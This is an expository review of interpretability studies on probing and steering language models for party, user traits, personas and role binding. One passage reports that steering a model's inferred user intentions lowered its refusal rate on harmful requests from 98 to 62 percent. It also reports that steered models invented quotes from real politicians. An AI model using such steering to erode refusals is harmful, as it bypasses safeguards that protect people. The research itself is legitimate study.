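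Zhang proposes deriving a direction from party manifestos instead and testing whether it can identify a named politician's party. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a politician's party from the text of a tweet rather than a name. Hu, Yang and colleagues use several political dimensions in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* because a single axis can mix different concepts.

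## Party affiliation and other traits read from what people write

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam tested whether a language model can infer an author's politics from text alone. The test used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, and Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B the text of one tweet at a time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, while linear probes on its activations were much more accurate.

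### How well the probes separate the parties

Tam recorded the activation in each of the 32 layers at the end of every tweet and trained one probe per layer. Tam measured each probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a random Democratic one. Chance is 0.5, and a probe with an AUC of 0.75 orders three of every four such pairs correctly.

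The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, which Tam chose for the later experiments, it was 0.945. It was 0.935 in cross-validation, which scores each tweet with a probe that was not trained on it.

These figures are AUCs, while the 64.4 percent is an accuracy, so they can't be compared directly. Tam points out that many tweets have no partisan content, which lowers accuracy more than AUC. If a third of each party's tweets were neutral and all got the same middling score, while the probe sorted the rest perfectly, only pairs of two neutral tweets would be decided by chance. The AUC would then be 0.944, but the accuracy would be 83 percent. On this estimate, the probe still beats the model's own answers by almost 20 points. Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. However,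 the probe was trained on roughly 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples.

The scores also don't fall into two separate groups. At layer 18, the parties' averages are 1.94 standard deviations apart. Two equally large bell curves show a dip between them only if their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so scores like these could form a single hump. That may be appropriate for tweets, many of which are neutral, but it doesn't support the idea of a discrete label for each party.

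### Recognising authors and topics

Tam does not report keeping each member's tweets together when splitting the data. Congress has 535 voting members at a time, so the average member must have contributed well over a hundred tweets. In a random five-way split, the probe would train on about four fifths of each member's tweets and be tested on the rest. It could therefore learn to recognise individual members.

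Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and Tam cites this as a tweet without a partisan signal. A probe trained on the greeting from some years can label it Republican in another year without detecting any politics. Personal style could help in the same way, since some members of Congress use distinctive abbreviations and many mention their home state. The language model may also recognise the author. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models can identify some authors from writing style alone, though the models they studied were much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B.

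Topic could inflate the score too. Members of the party out of power attack the administration, and members of the party in power announce its achievements. A probe trained on tweets from every year can learn who complained about what and when. A stricter test would train on some members and years, test on others, and compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words. The comparison is still needed despite the low AUC in the earliest layers, which does not show that the words themselves reveal little. The activation at the last token starts with information about that token and gains information about earlier words from layer to layer.

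Tam's sparse autoencoders suggest that topics make up part of the direction. The dictionary had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active on any tweet. In a first version without this limit, more than 27,000 were active on average. At layer 18, a probe on the features had an AUC of 0.911, close to the 0.935 for the full activations. Five of the ten features with the largest weights had clear partisan themes. One responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. But one of the ten responded to heated rhetoric from either party, and its top 30 tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

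The probe therefore seems to add up issue-specific talking points rather than detect a single "Republican" or "Democrat" label. Talking points are part of partisanship, but a symbol for a party would also have to distinguish the parties on issues the training tweets did not cover.

### One partisan direction or several

Tam also tried a simpler direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones. At layer 18, its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's result as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. But such a gap can arise even if one direction separates the parties perfectly, as in this invented layer with two units:

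| Tweet | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, casual | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Republican, formal | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Democratic, casual | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Democratic, formal | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The party averages are (4, 3) and (2, 3). Their difference is (2, 0), which uses only unit 1. On that unit, the formal Democratic tweet scores higher than the casual Republican one, so the AUC is 0.75. A probe can subtract unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel out formality, which raises the AUC to 1. The difference of averages does badly because it ignores other variation that affects the same units, and tweets vary in many ways besides party.

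A better way to look for further dimensions would be to delete the probe's direction and fit a new probe to what is left, as Jiang did for other properties. Tam does not report doing this.

The example also shows why a direction that predicts party well may not work well for changing it. Adding (1, −1) to the casual Democratic tweet at (0, 1) gives (1, 0). The probe classifies this point as Republican, but the casual Republican tweet is at (2, 1), and no tweet in the table has a unit 2 value of 0.

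### Steering the model's opinions

Tam nevertheless used the probe's direction to change the model's activations while it completed 150 prompts on disputed issues. Tam either deleted the direction at layer 18 or pushed the activation left or right along it by 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length.

Steering reversed the position taken in some completions. The model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when steered left, but called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. In other cases, only the style of argument changed. Steering in either direction produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, but one completion quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid and the other listed medical associations. The model also invented statements and attributed them to real people, such as a prediction by the Republican congressman Mo Brooks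 that taxes would rise by 20 to 30 percent under Medicare for All.

Steering along the direction also changed the model's answers to some prompts that were not openly political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. According to Tam, its advice on cars and home energy did not change.

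Tam calls the changes systematic, but does not report how many of the 150 prompts gave the expected shift or what steering with random directions of the same strength would do. Some of the printed examples don't fit. Adding justices to the Supreme Court is an idea associated with Democrats, yet steering left made the model invent a warning against it from Barack Obama, and steering right made the model describe it as a power grab by Trump. On the same prompt, the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam deleted the direction, so it can fabricate without partisan steering. The examples are good evidence that the direction can influence what the model writes, but they provide little evidence of how reliably it does so.

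Deleting the direction did not make the model neutral either. It still wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that a political lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild the signal. The deletion method could also be responsible, because it sets the activation's position along the direction to zero, which may not be the midpoint between the parties. If Democratic tweets averaged 2 and Republican tweets 4, zero would be further to the Democratic side than the average Democratic tweet. Also, a sentence that begins "Medicare for All would" almost has to take a side.

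### Economic, diplomatic, civil and social positions

Left and right may need more than one direction because they combine several disagreements. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies. They therefore split left and right into four dimensions. For each of 970 news headlines, they had GPT-4o write statements from both sides of a dimension, about 10,000 in total. They then looked for a direction for each dimension in eight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

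The table shows the two sides of each dimension, and the accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3 8B when classifying new statements as left or right:

| Dimension | Left | Right | Difference of averages | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Social | Progress | Tradition | 87.1% | 96.5% |

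Averaged over the four dimensions, the probes scored 92 to 96 percent in all eight models. The difference of averages scored from 64 percent in the smallest Gemma model to 92 percent in Llama 3 8B. Part of this gap may arise because the probe learned its own cut-off between left and right, while Hu and colleagues fixed the cut-off at zero for the difference of averages.

The high scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o wrote the statements from lists of typical ideas, such as progressive taxation and border control, and a classifier that only looks for such phrases might also do well. Hu and colleagues found that a probe trained on a single left–right axis was nearly as accurate as the four separate probes on new statements of the same kind. It did worse on statements based on a political quiz and a media-bias survey, where the four probes remained accurate. This result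 favours several dimensions over one, although the lists of ideas also came from that quiz.

Hu and colleagues compared the directions for these dimensions to see whether the models represent them separately. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17, meaning the directions were nearly at right angles. They conclude that the model mixes up some left-wing and right-wing concepts in its early layers and separates them later.

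The early overlap of 0.85 comes from a method that takes the leading PCA direction of the differences between paired left and right statements. In an early layer, that direction could reflect length or tone rather than politics, which would explain the overlap. This method was also the weakest classifier, with average accuracies of 50 to 84 percent. The later separation is easier to accept, but the dimensions cover different topics, such as taxes and gun laws, so the directions could differ in topic as well as in ideology.

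Hu and colleagues give examples of steering but no success rate. They asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth and changed layers 15 to 25. Steering left produced an answer that questioned the legitimacy of inheritance, while steering right with a strength of 2 produced an enthusiastic one. At 2.5, the text became repetitions of words such as "believe" and "support".

They also used the activations at each layer to see which next words ranked highest when the model judged a tax increase on the rich. Steering the model to the political right changed the top-ranked words from positive to negative, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced them, probably as the start of a statement that the question is subjective. Training a model to avoid political opinions may therefore hide an intervention's effect on its internal state.

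### Age, gender and education in conversation

Tam describes the partisan direction as part of how models represent their users. But the tweets came from politicians who were not talking to the model, and none of the experiments tested whether a user's apparent party changes the model's answers to that user. Other researchers have looked directly for representations of the user.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Their dashboard shows users the probes' readings as the conversation goes on. The Berkman Klein Center's article about the project, *black box* (2025), explains that even "Hi, how are you?" might change the inferred age from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might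 change it to older adult.

The probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate, but on conversations in which language models had played users with the given traits. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using any language model's activations:

| | Chance | Words and letters | Chen and colleagues' probe | Words and letters, tested on a different model's conversations |
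|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 90% |

The text alone predicts the traits about as well as the activations do. The classifier did worse when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat (last column), so it relies partly on the style of the model that wrote them. Garg concludes that the original scores can neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its user. Comparing text with activations would also help interpret the results from Tam's tweets and from the statements that GPT-4o wrote for Hu and colleagues.

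Traits are harder to detect in what real users write. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes probes for users' traits in two datasets of conversations. In some later layers, the probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, except for education with the model Gemma on one dataset. When another model, Kimi, was asked to name the traits, it scored 58.6 out of 100 for gender and 50.5 for age, compared with 33.3 for random guessing, but only 33.0 for education.

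Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied models' beliefs about their users, whether or not those beliefs were true. Using real conversations and adversarial prompts, they asked three models multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, including gender, education and political orientation. They used the models' answers as labels, and probes on the activations predicted these answers with scores of 0.70 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each category equally.

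Probes trained on prompts with an added cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations. Those probes are clearly not invariant, though part of the drop may be because the labels changed from the trait the cue indicated to the trait the model inferred.

To test whether a model uses the information it encodes about a user, Holmov and colleagues compressed each conversation's activation into 128 numbers. They trained one set of weights to read these numbers from the model and another to write them into a copy that had not seen the conversation, so that the copy would give the same answers about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering through this interface changed the answer about the chosen attribute in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for steering the full activation with a difference of averages and 13 percent for random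 vectors. The success of steering therefore depends heavily on where and how one writes the information, even if a simple probe can read it.

But the steering also changed 37 percent of the answers about other attributes, so the attributes are only partly separable. The steering affected more than answers about the user. When the researchers made the user's intentions appear more benign, the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 percent. Changing the user's apparent gender had about as little effect on refusals as random steering.

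Single neurons may contribute to such inferences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a model's guess about the gender of a user who likes the gym and lifting heavy weights, and identifies gender-related neurons that contribute to it. This guess is based on a stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that, for several groups, stereotyped cues still influenced models' inferences after users said they belonged to a different group. Using a probe to steer the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected this.

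## How an assumed political persona rearranges other concepts

Democrats and Republicans mean much the same thing by the word "liberal", even if they disagree about whether being liberal is good. If a direction in a language model works as a symbol for "liberal", it should likewise keep its meaning whether the model is imitating a Democrat or a Republican. A persona is a character or viewpoint that a model is prompted to adopt. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined how political personas affect the relations between a model's concepts, and found that "liberal" moves towards "good" under a liberal persona and away from it under a conservative one.

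### Axes built from opposite words

The main experiments gave Llama 3.1 8B one of four instructions at the start of the conversation. Two were to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican. The other two, which served as neutral conditions, were to respond as a helpful AI assistant and an empty instruction.

To represent a word, Kozlowski and colleagues inserted it into five short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at the last token of each. They took these from layer 24 of 32. Each axis comes from ten pairs of opposites:

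axis = average of (positive word − negative word) over the ten pairs

In an invented layer with two units, the activations are (3, 2) for "good", (1, 1) for "bad", (4, 0) for "great" and (0, 1) for "terrible". Subtracting "bad" from "good" gives (2, 1), and subtracting "terrible" from "great" gives (4, −1). The average of these differences, (3, 0), is the axis. Unit 2 cancels out because the two pairs differ on it in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between a word's activation and the axis measures how far the word leans towards "good".

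The researchers built 33 such axes, including liberal–conservative, good–bad and soft–hard, and placed 9,493 common words on them. They repeated this for each of the four instructions, so each has its own axes and word positions.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) provides independent evidence that axes of this kind capture meaning. It compares the positions of 360 words on 32 axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 for the weakest axes to over 0.8 for the strongest, so some axes are much more trustworthy than others.

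### How the angles change

With an empty instruction, words' positions on the liberal–conservative axis were almost uncorrelated with their positions on the good–bad axis (r = .02). With the helpful-assistant instruction, leaning liberal correlated weakly with leaning good (r = .21). This correlation rose to .75 under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, words that leaned conservative tended to lean good instead (r = .79).

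The angles between the axes also changed. To picture this in two dimensions, let "good" be the vector (1, 0). Without a persona, "liberal" is close to (0, 1), nearly at right angles to "good". Under the liberal persona, the cosine similarity between the two is 0.39, which puts "liberal" at (0.39, 0.92), 67 degrees from "good". Under the conservative persona, it is −0.47, which puts "liberal" at (−0.47, 0.88), 118 degrees from "good".

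The correlations across words are stronger than these cosines because they also depend on how the words are spread out, so a moderate tilt can reorder the words considerably. If words varied equally in every direction, the correlation under the liberal persona would be about 0.39. In the two-dimensional picture, it would reach 0.75 if the words' variance along the good–bad direction were about seven times their variance at right angles to it.

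Other pairs of axes changed too:

| Cosine similarity between | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberal" and "us" (as opposed to "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| "Liberal" and "wise" | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| "Collective" and "good" | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| "Soft" and "good" | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| "Soft" and "strong" | −0.26 | −0.55 |

The changes to "liberal" are the easiest to anticipate, since partisans prefer their own side. They are also related to one another. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the first three PCA directions account for more than a third of the variation among the axes in Llama 3.1 70B and more than 45 percent in a smaller Llama model, and that the first direction closely matches good–bad. A single shift of "liberal" towards approval would therefore also bring it closer to "wise" and "successful". The results for "soft" and "collective" are more informative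 because the instructions mention neither softness nor collectivism. These results match research in political psychology that links conservatism with strictness and individualism.

### Other models and partisan text

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to find out whether they change in the same way. For each of the 528 pairs of the 33 axes, they subtracted the cosine similarity under the conservative persona from the one under the liberal persona, then correlated these differences between models. They used differences because most of the raw cosines hardly depend on the persona, so correlating those would have shown little. The average correlation between models was .84.

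They then compared the models with word2vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. They trained one set of vectors on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and another on conservative ones, using about 69 million tokens for each. The differences between the two sets correlated with the differences between the personas at .64 on average. A one-sentence instruction therefore has some of the same effect as training on one side's texts.

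Both correlations may depend heavily on the liberal–conservative axis, which changed by far the most and belongs to 32 of the 528 pairs. Recomputing them without that axis would show how well the subtler changes agree. The researchers also chose the word2vec settings after trying several configurations, which may have raised the second correlation somewhat.

### Whether the angles affect answers

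Kozlowski and Boutyline had already found that steering a word along one axis also changes the model's ratings of it on other axes, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, makes the model more likely to call it soft. If personas change the angles between axes, they should also change these side effects.

Kozlowski and colleagues therefore steered along one axis while asking the model which end of another axis it associated with a word. They did this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes and averaged each side effect over 1,000 words. The table shows how well different sets of angles predicted the side effects:

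| Side effects under | Same persona's angles | Helpful assistant's angles | Opposite persona's angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal persona | .59 | .54 | .44 |
| Conservative persona | .74 | .64 | .57 |

The angles between axes under one persona also predict steering effects under the other fairly well, because the two personas share much of their geometry. Comparing the differences between personas removes this shared part. When two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one axis also tended to affect the other more under the liberal persona (r = .69).

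This shows that the changed angles affect the output, but it doesn't show that the personas process the same vector differently. The researchers appear to have steered each persona with its own version of each axis. Under the liberal persona, the vector for "liberal" already points partly toward "good", so adding it could produce more "good" answers under any persona. Steering both personas with the same vector would test whether they process it differently. The researchers also intervened at the last token, which directly produces the answer. In the earlier study, Kozlowski and Boutyline changed only the tokens of the word being rated.

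### A change of meaning or a change of opinion

These results may mean that the representation of "liberal" depends on context, so the model has no single symbol for it, or that a stable core combines with a signal from the persona. Much of the geometry stays the same under both personas. For example, "lawyer" remains close to "attorney", and kind–cruel to good–bad. Across all pairs of axes, the cosine similarity differs between the personas by only 0.10 on average.

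The simplest version of the stable-core reading treats a persona as a fixed vector p that the model adds to every activation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes a related view, mapping hundreds of character types as positions in a low-dimensional space. But a fixed vector cannot explain changed angles, because it cancels out when one word is subtracted from its opposite:

(good + p) − (bad + p) = good − bad

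The persona's signal must therefore differ from word to word, but the core can still be stable. Suppose unit 1 always stands for approval and unit 2 for political side. Without a persona, "liberal" is (0, 1) and "conservative" is (0, −1). The liberal persona raises unit 1 by 0.5 for words on the liberal side and lowers it by 0.5 for words on the conservative side. The difference between the two words changes from (0, 2) to (1, 2), and its cosine similarity with (1, 0), the direction of approval, rises from 0 to 0.45. Only the simulated approval has changed, while both units have kept their meanings. An axis built from whole activations cannot distinguish this from a change in what "liberal" means.

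Two details favour a change of opinion. First, some prompts ask what comes to mind when the model hears a word, and by the last token the model is preparing its answer. The activation there may reflect what the persona is about to say about the word as well as what the word means. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens after the instruction, the changes in angle followed the same pattern but were about half as large. Second, the opposite political associations appear only about halfway through the network. In the earliest layers, the relation between "liberal" and "good" is weak and similar in all four conditions.

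Other studies also find that personas have more complicated effects in later layers. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, compared the activations for prompts with a persona, a task, both or neither. If the persona and task contribute separately, their combined change should equal the sum of their individual changes. Xu replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with the one this sum predicts and measured how far the model's predictions for the next ten tokens diverged from normal. The sum worked well in early layers but badly in later ones. In a Gemma model with 26 layers, the median divergence rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.03 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. The personas included Warren Buffett and Yoda, so the result may not apply exactly to political ones.

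*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations for statements that people with particular politics, ethics or personalities would agree with. In three models, large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers. This fits the same order, although reading a conservative statement differs from adopting a conservative persona.

### How stable other directions are

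Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on a model without a persona, and these probes gave politically slanted readings of disputed statements when the model adopted a political persona. Readings of settled facts seem to be more stable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as Charles Darwin. They then probed its response to false claims that people of the time believed, such as the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on 300 in-character answers raised these claims' scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the claims in only 14 percent of cases.

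More intensive character training raised the claims by 0.12. It also rotated the truth direction, whose average cosine similarity with the original was only 0.40, compared with 0.82 after the lighter training. Unlike a change of context, however, this training changes the model's weights.

A conversation can reverse a linear probe's readings without any further training of the model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, including on prompts that told the model to give opposite answers. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. The probe's readings reversed for questions about the model's own experiences but stayed roughly the same for basic science. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious,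 the readings switched with each side's turn. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had little effect, so the model's role seems to matter more than the topic.

Even a neutral question can change the direction a probe finds. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without a question asking whether the statement is correct. The directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles, while those found with differently worded questions were closely aligned. Jiang's deletion experiments showed that a network can store the same fact more than once, so two different directions need not mean two different representations. But the probes trained without the question also became much less accurate in some layers when the question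 was present.

The best evidence for a stable core comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested one fixed direction across personas. The study had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks as its usual assistant self and trained a probe to predict how much it preferred each task. When applied to other personas, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the preferences of an evil persona, even though those preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have failed on the evil persona.

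Steering with the same direction also worked for the other six personas tested. On average, it changed the probability of choosing a given task from about 5 to 95 percent. The direction seems to represent "what I prefer", and the persona determines which tasks score highly on it. This resembles the Othello network, where "mine" and "yours" kept their meanings while the colours they referred to changed. However, the match between personas is imperfect because each probe remains biased towards the persona it was trained on.

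The parts of a network that represent a concept similarly across formats may also differ from the parts that most affect its answers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave models examples of relations such as opposites, in English, in French and as multiple-choice questions. They built one kind of vector from the attention heads with the most effect on the answers, and another from the heads whose outputs were most similar for the same relation across formats. In each of the four models, the two sets of top 20 heads had at most four heads in common.

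In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". The vectors from the influential heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when they came from English examples. Those from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and those from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely. The vectors from the more consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format. Across all the tests, however, their effects were usually smaller when the formats matched.

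*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar division for truth, with general directions that detect it across many domains and narrower ones that work better for steering. So a direction that passes the invariance test may not be the one the model mainly relies on.

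## Keeping track of who did what: evidence of role structure in language models

The directions described in the previous sections mark that something is present, such as voicing, a familiar name or a conservative slant. To pass the test of binding, a network must also record who did what, so that it can distinguish "The Democrat criticized the Republican" from "The Republican criticized the Democrat".

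### Adding words and multiplying them by roles

Adding up a sentence's word vectors loses the information about who did what. If "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (0, 3) and "chase" is (1, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (3, 5).

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, build each combination of item and role, such as "cats as the chaser", from two reusable vectors. A filler vector stands for the item, and a role vector for its position. Their tensor product, or outer product, is a grid of every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence. If a network instead had a separate direction for every combination, 10,000 nouns in 20 roles would need 200,000 unrelated directions, and what the network learned from sentences about cats that chase things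 would not help it represent cats as the chased.

Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for the chaser and (1, −1) for the chased, and leave out the verb:

| | Top row of the grid | Bottom row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats" as chaser | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| "Dogs" as chased | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| **Sum: cats chase dogs** | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |
| "Dogs" as chaser | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| "Cats" as chased | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
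| **Sum: dogs chase cats** | 2, −2 | 4, 2 |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find the chaser in the first one, we multiply each row by the chaser's role vector and add up the products. The top row gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the bottom row gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing (4, 2) by the role vector's squared length, which is 2, gives (2, 1), the vector for "cats". The same steps with the role vector (1, −1) give (0, 6), and then (0, 3), the vector for "dogs".

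The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. A similar procedure works whenever no role vector is a combination of the others. If both roles had the vector (1, 1), both sentences would have the rows (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the order would be lost again.

### An equation in place of the activations

Nobody builds tensor products into ordinary networks, but McCoy and colleagues tested whether training produces activations with this structure anyway. Their method, DISCOVER, fits the equation

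E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

to a network's activations. Here f and r are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the grid into a vector of the right size. The researchers decide which fillers and roles an input contains. An algorithm then finds the values of f, r, W and b that bring E as close as possible to the real activations. Finally, the researchers put E in place of the activation and let the rest of the network produce its answer. The fitting never rewards correct answers, so if the network still answers correctly, E must contain what the network needs.

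Such an equation could easily fail, because it is rigid. If the roles are a letter's positions counted from the left, then for lists of letters

E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) = E(VMZ)

must hold, which is the same kind of arithmetic that Choi and colleagues tested on phones.

McCoy and colleagues started with small networks of four designs, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The roles that worked best combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. Average accuracy with these roles was above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3 percent in the other. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to adding up the letters, worked well only for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. A set of 729 roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than the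 21 based on position, so more roles did not guarantee a better fit.

They then studied seven language models, training a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its final full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed every sentence correctly from both the real activations and the equation's output. For more complex sentences, it did better with the equation's output. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96 percent of sentences from the equation's output and 71 percent from the real activations.

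McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models contain a noisy version of the structure that the equation expresses exactly. But the equation is given the actual words and roles of each sentence, so it can supply details that an activation has lost. The 96 percent therefore shows that the decoder relies on this structure, but it doesn't show that the model retains that much of each sentence.

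### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

The decoder was not part of the language models, so McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-OSS itself produce answers from the equation's output. They replaced its activations in all 25 layers for every part of the prompt that differed between examples. The model did six tasks:

| Task | Example | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 | Over 96% |
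| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Code | Predict what a short Python program returns | Over 96% |
| Passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" | 94% |
| Tense | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The spy helps the poet" | Over 96% |
| Question | "The spy would help the poet" becomes "Would the spy help the poet?" | Over 96% |

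The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in list x". Their definitions also relied on the assumption that the activation at each word contains all the words before it. With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task, and the largest gap was in arithmetic.

This is strong evidence that an equation of this form can substitute for the model's activations, but weaker evidence about which roles the model uses. The researchers wrote the rules that assign the roles, using as many as 3,771 roles for the code task. The equation can fit well even if the assumed structure contains more than the model encodes. On the language tasks, roles based only on word order did nearly as well as grammatical ones. Other mathematical schemes for binding are special cases of the same equation, so a good fit does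 not distinguish between them.

### Moving "clever" to another noun

If the equation describes how GPT-OSS stores a sentence, it should be possible to change one part of the sentence and leave the rest alone. Take "The spy helped the clever poet". McCoy and colleagues subtract the product of "clever" and the role "adjective describing the object", then add the product of "clever" and "adjective describing the subject":

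E′ = E − W(f ⊗ r_object) + W(f ⊗ r_subject)

The model should now respond as if the sentence were "The clever spy helped the poet". Ordinary steering with a direction for "clever" could strengthen the idea of cleverness but would not specify who is clever.

Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time on average. Moving an adjective in the tense task worked in 98.0 percent of cases, moving a relative clause in 95.8 percent and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2 percent. Swapping two numbers in a sum worked in 97.8 percent, and moving a letter from one Python list to another in 95.0 percent.

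These edits also changed the activations of every later word that should contain a trace of the edited one. When the researchers changed only the edited word's activation, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's activation, and its role in activations across the sentence.

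McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits only change a word's place in the sequence, using pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but have different grammatical effects. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place transfers it from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move transfers it from the object to a phrase about the object.

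If only word order mattered, the vector for one edit would work on the other sentence. With prepositional phrases, the swapped vectors worked at most 7 percent of the time, and the correct ones at least 94 percent. With relative clauses, the swapped vectors worked up to 61 percent of the time. Grammatical roles clearly matter, but in some constructions word order, or something closely related to it, also seems to contribute.

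### Combinations that the equation has not seen

With enough dimensions, the equation could fit well even if the network used 200,000 unrelated directions, because the filler and role vectors can give every pair its own arbitrary code. "Scientist" as subject would then have nothing in common with "scientist" as object. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the fitting. They might fit the equation to "scientist" only as an object and "doctor" as a subject, then use it to predict the activation for "scientist" as a subject. This prediction can succeed only if the network combines words and roles in a consistent way.

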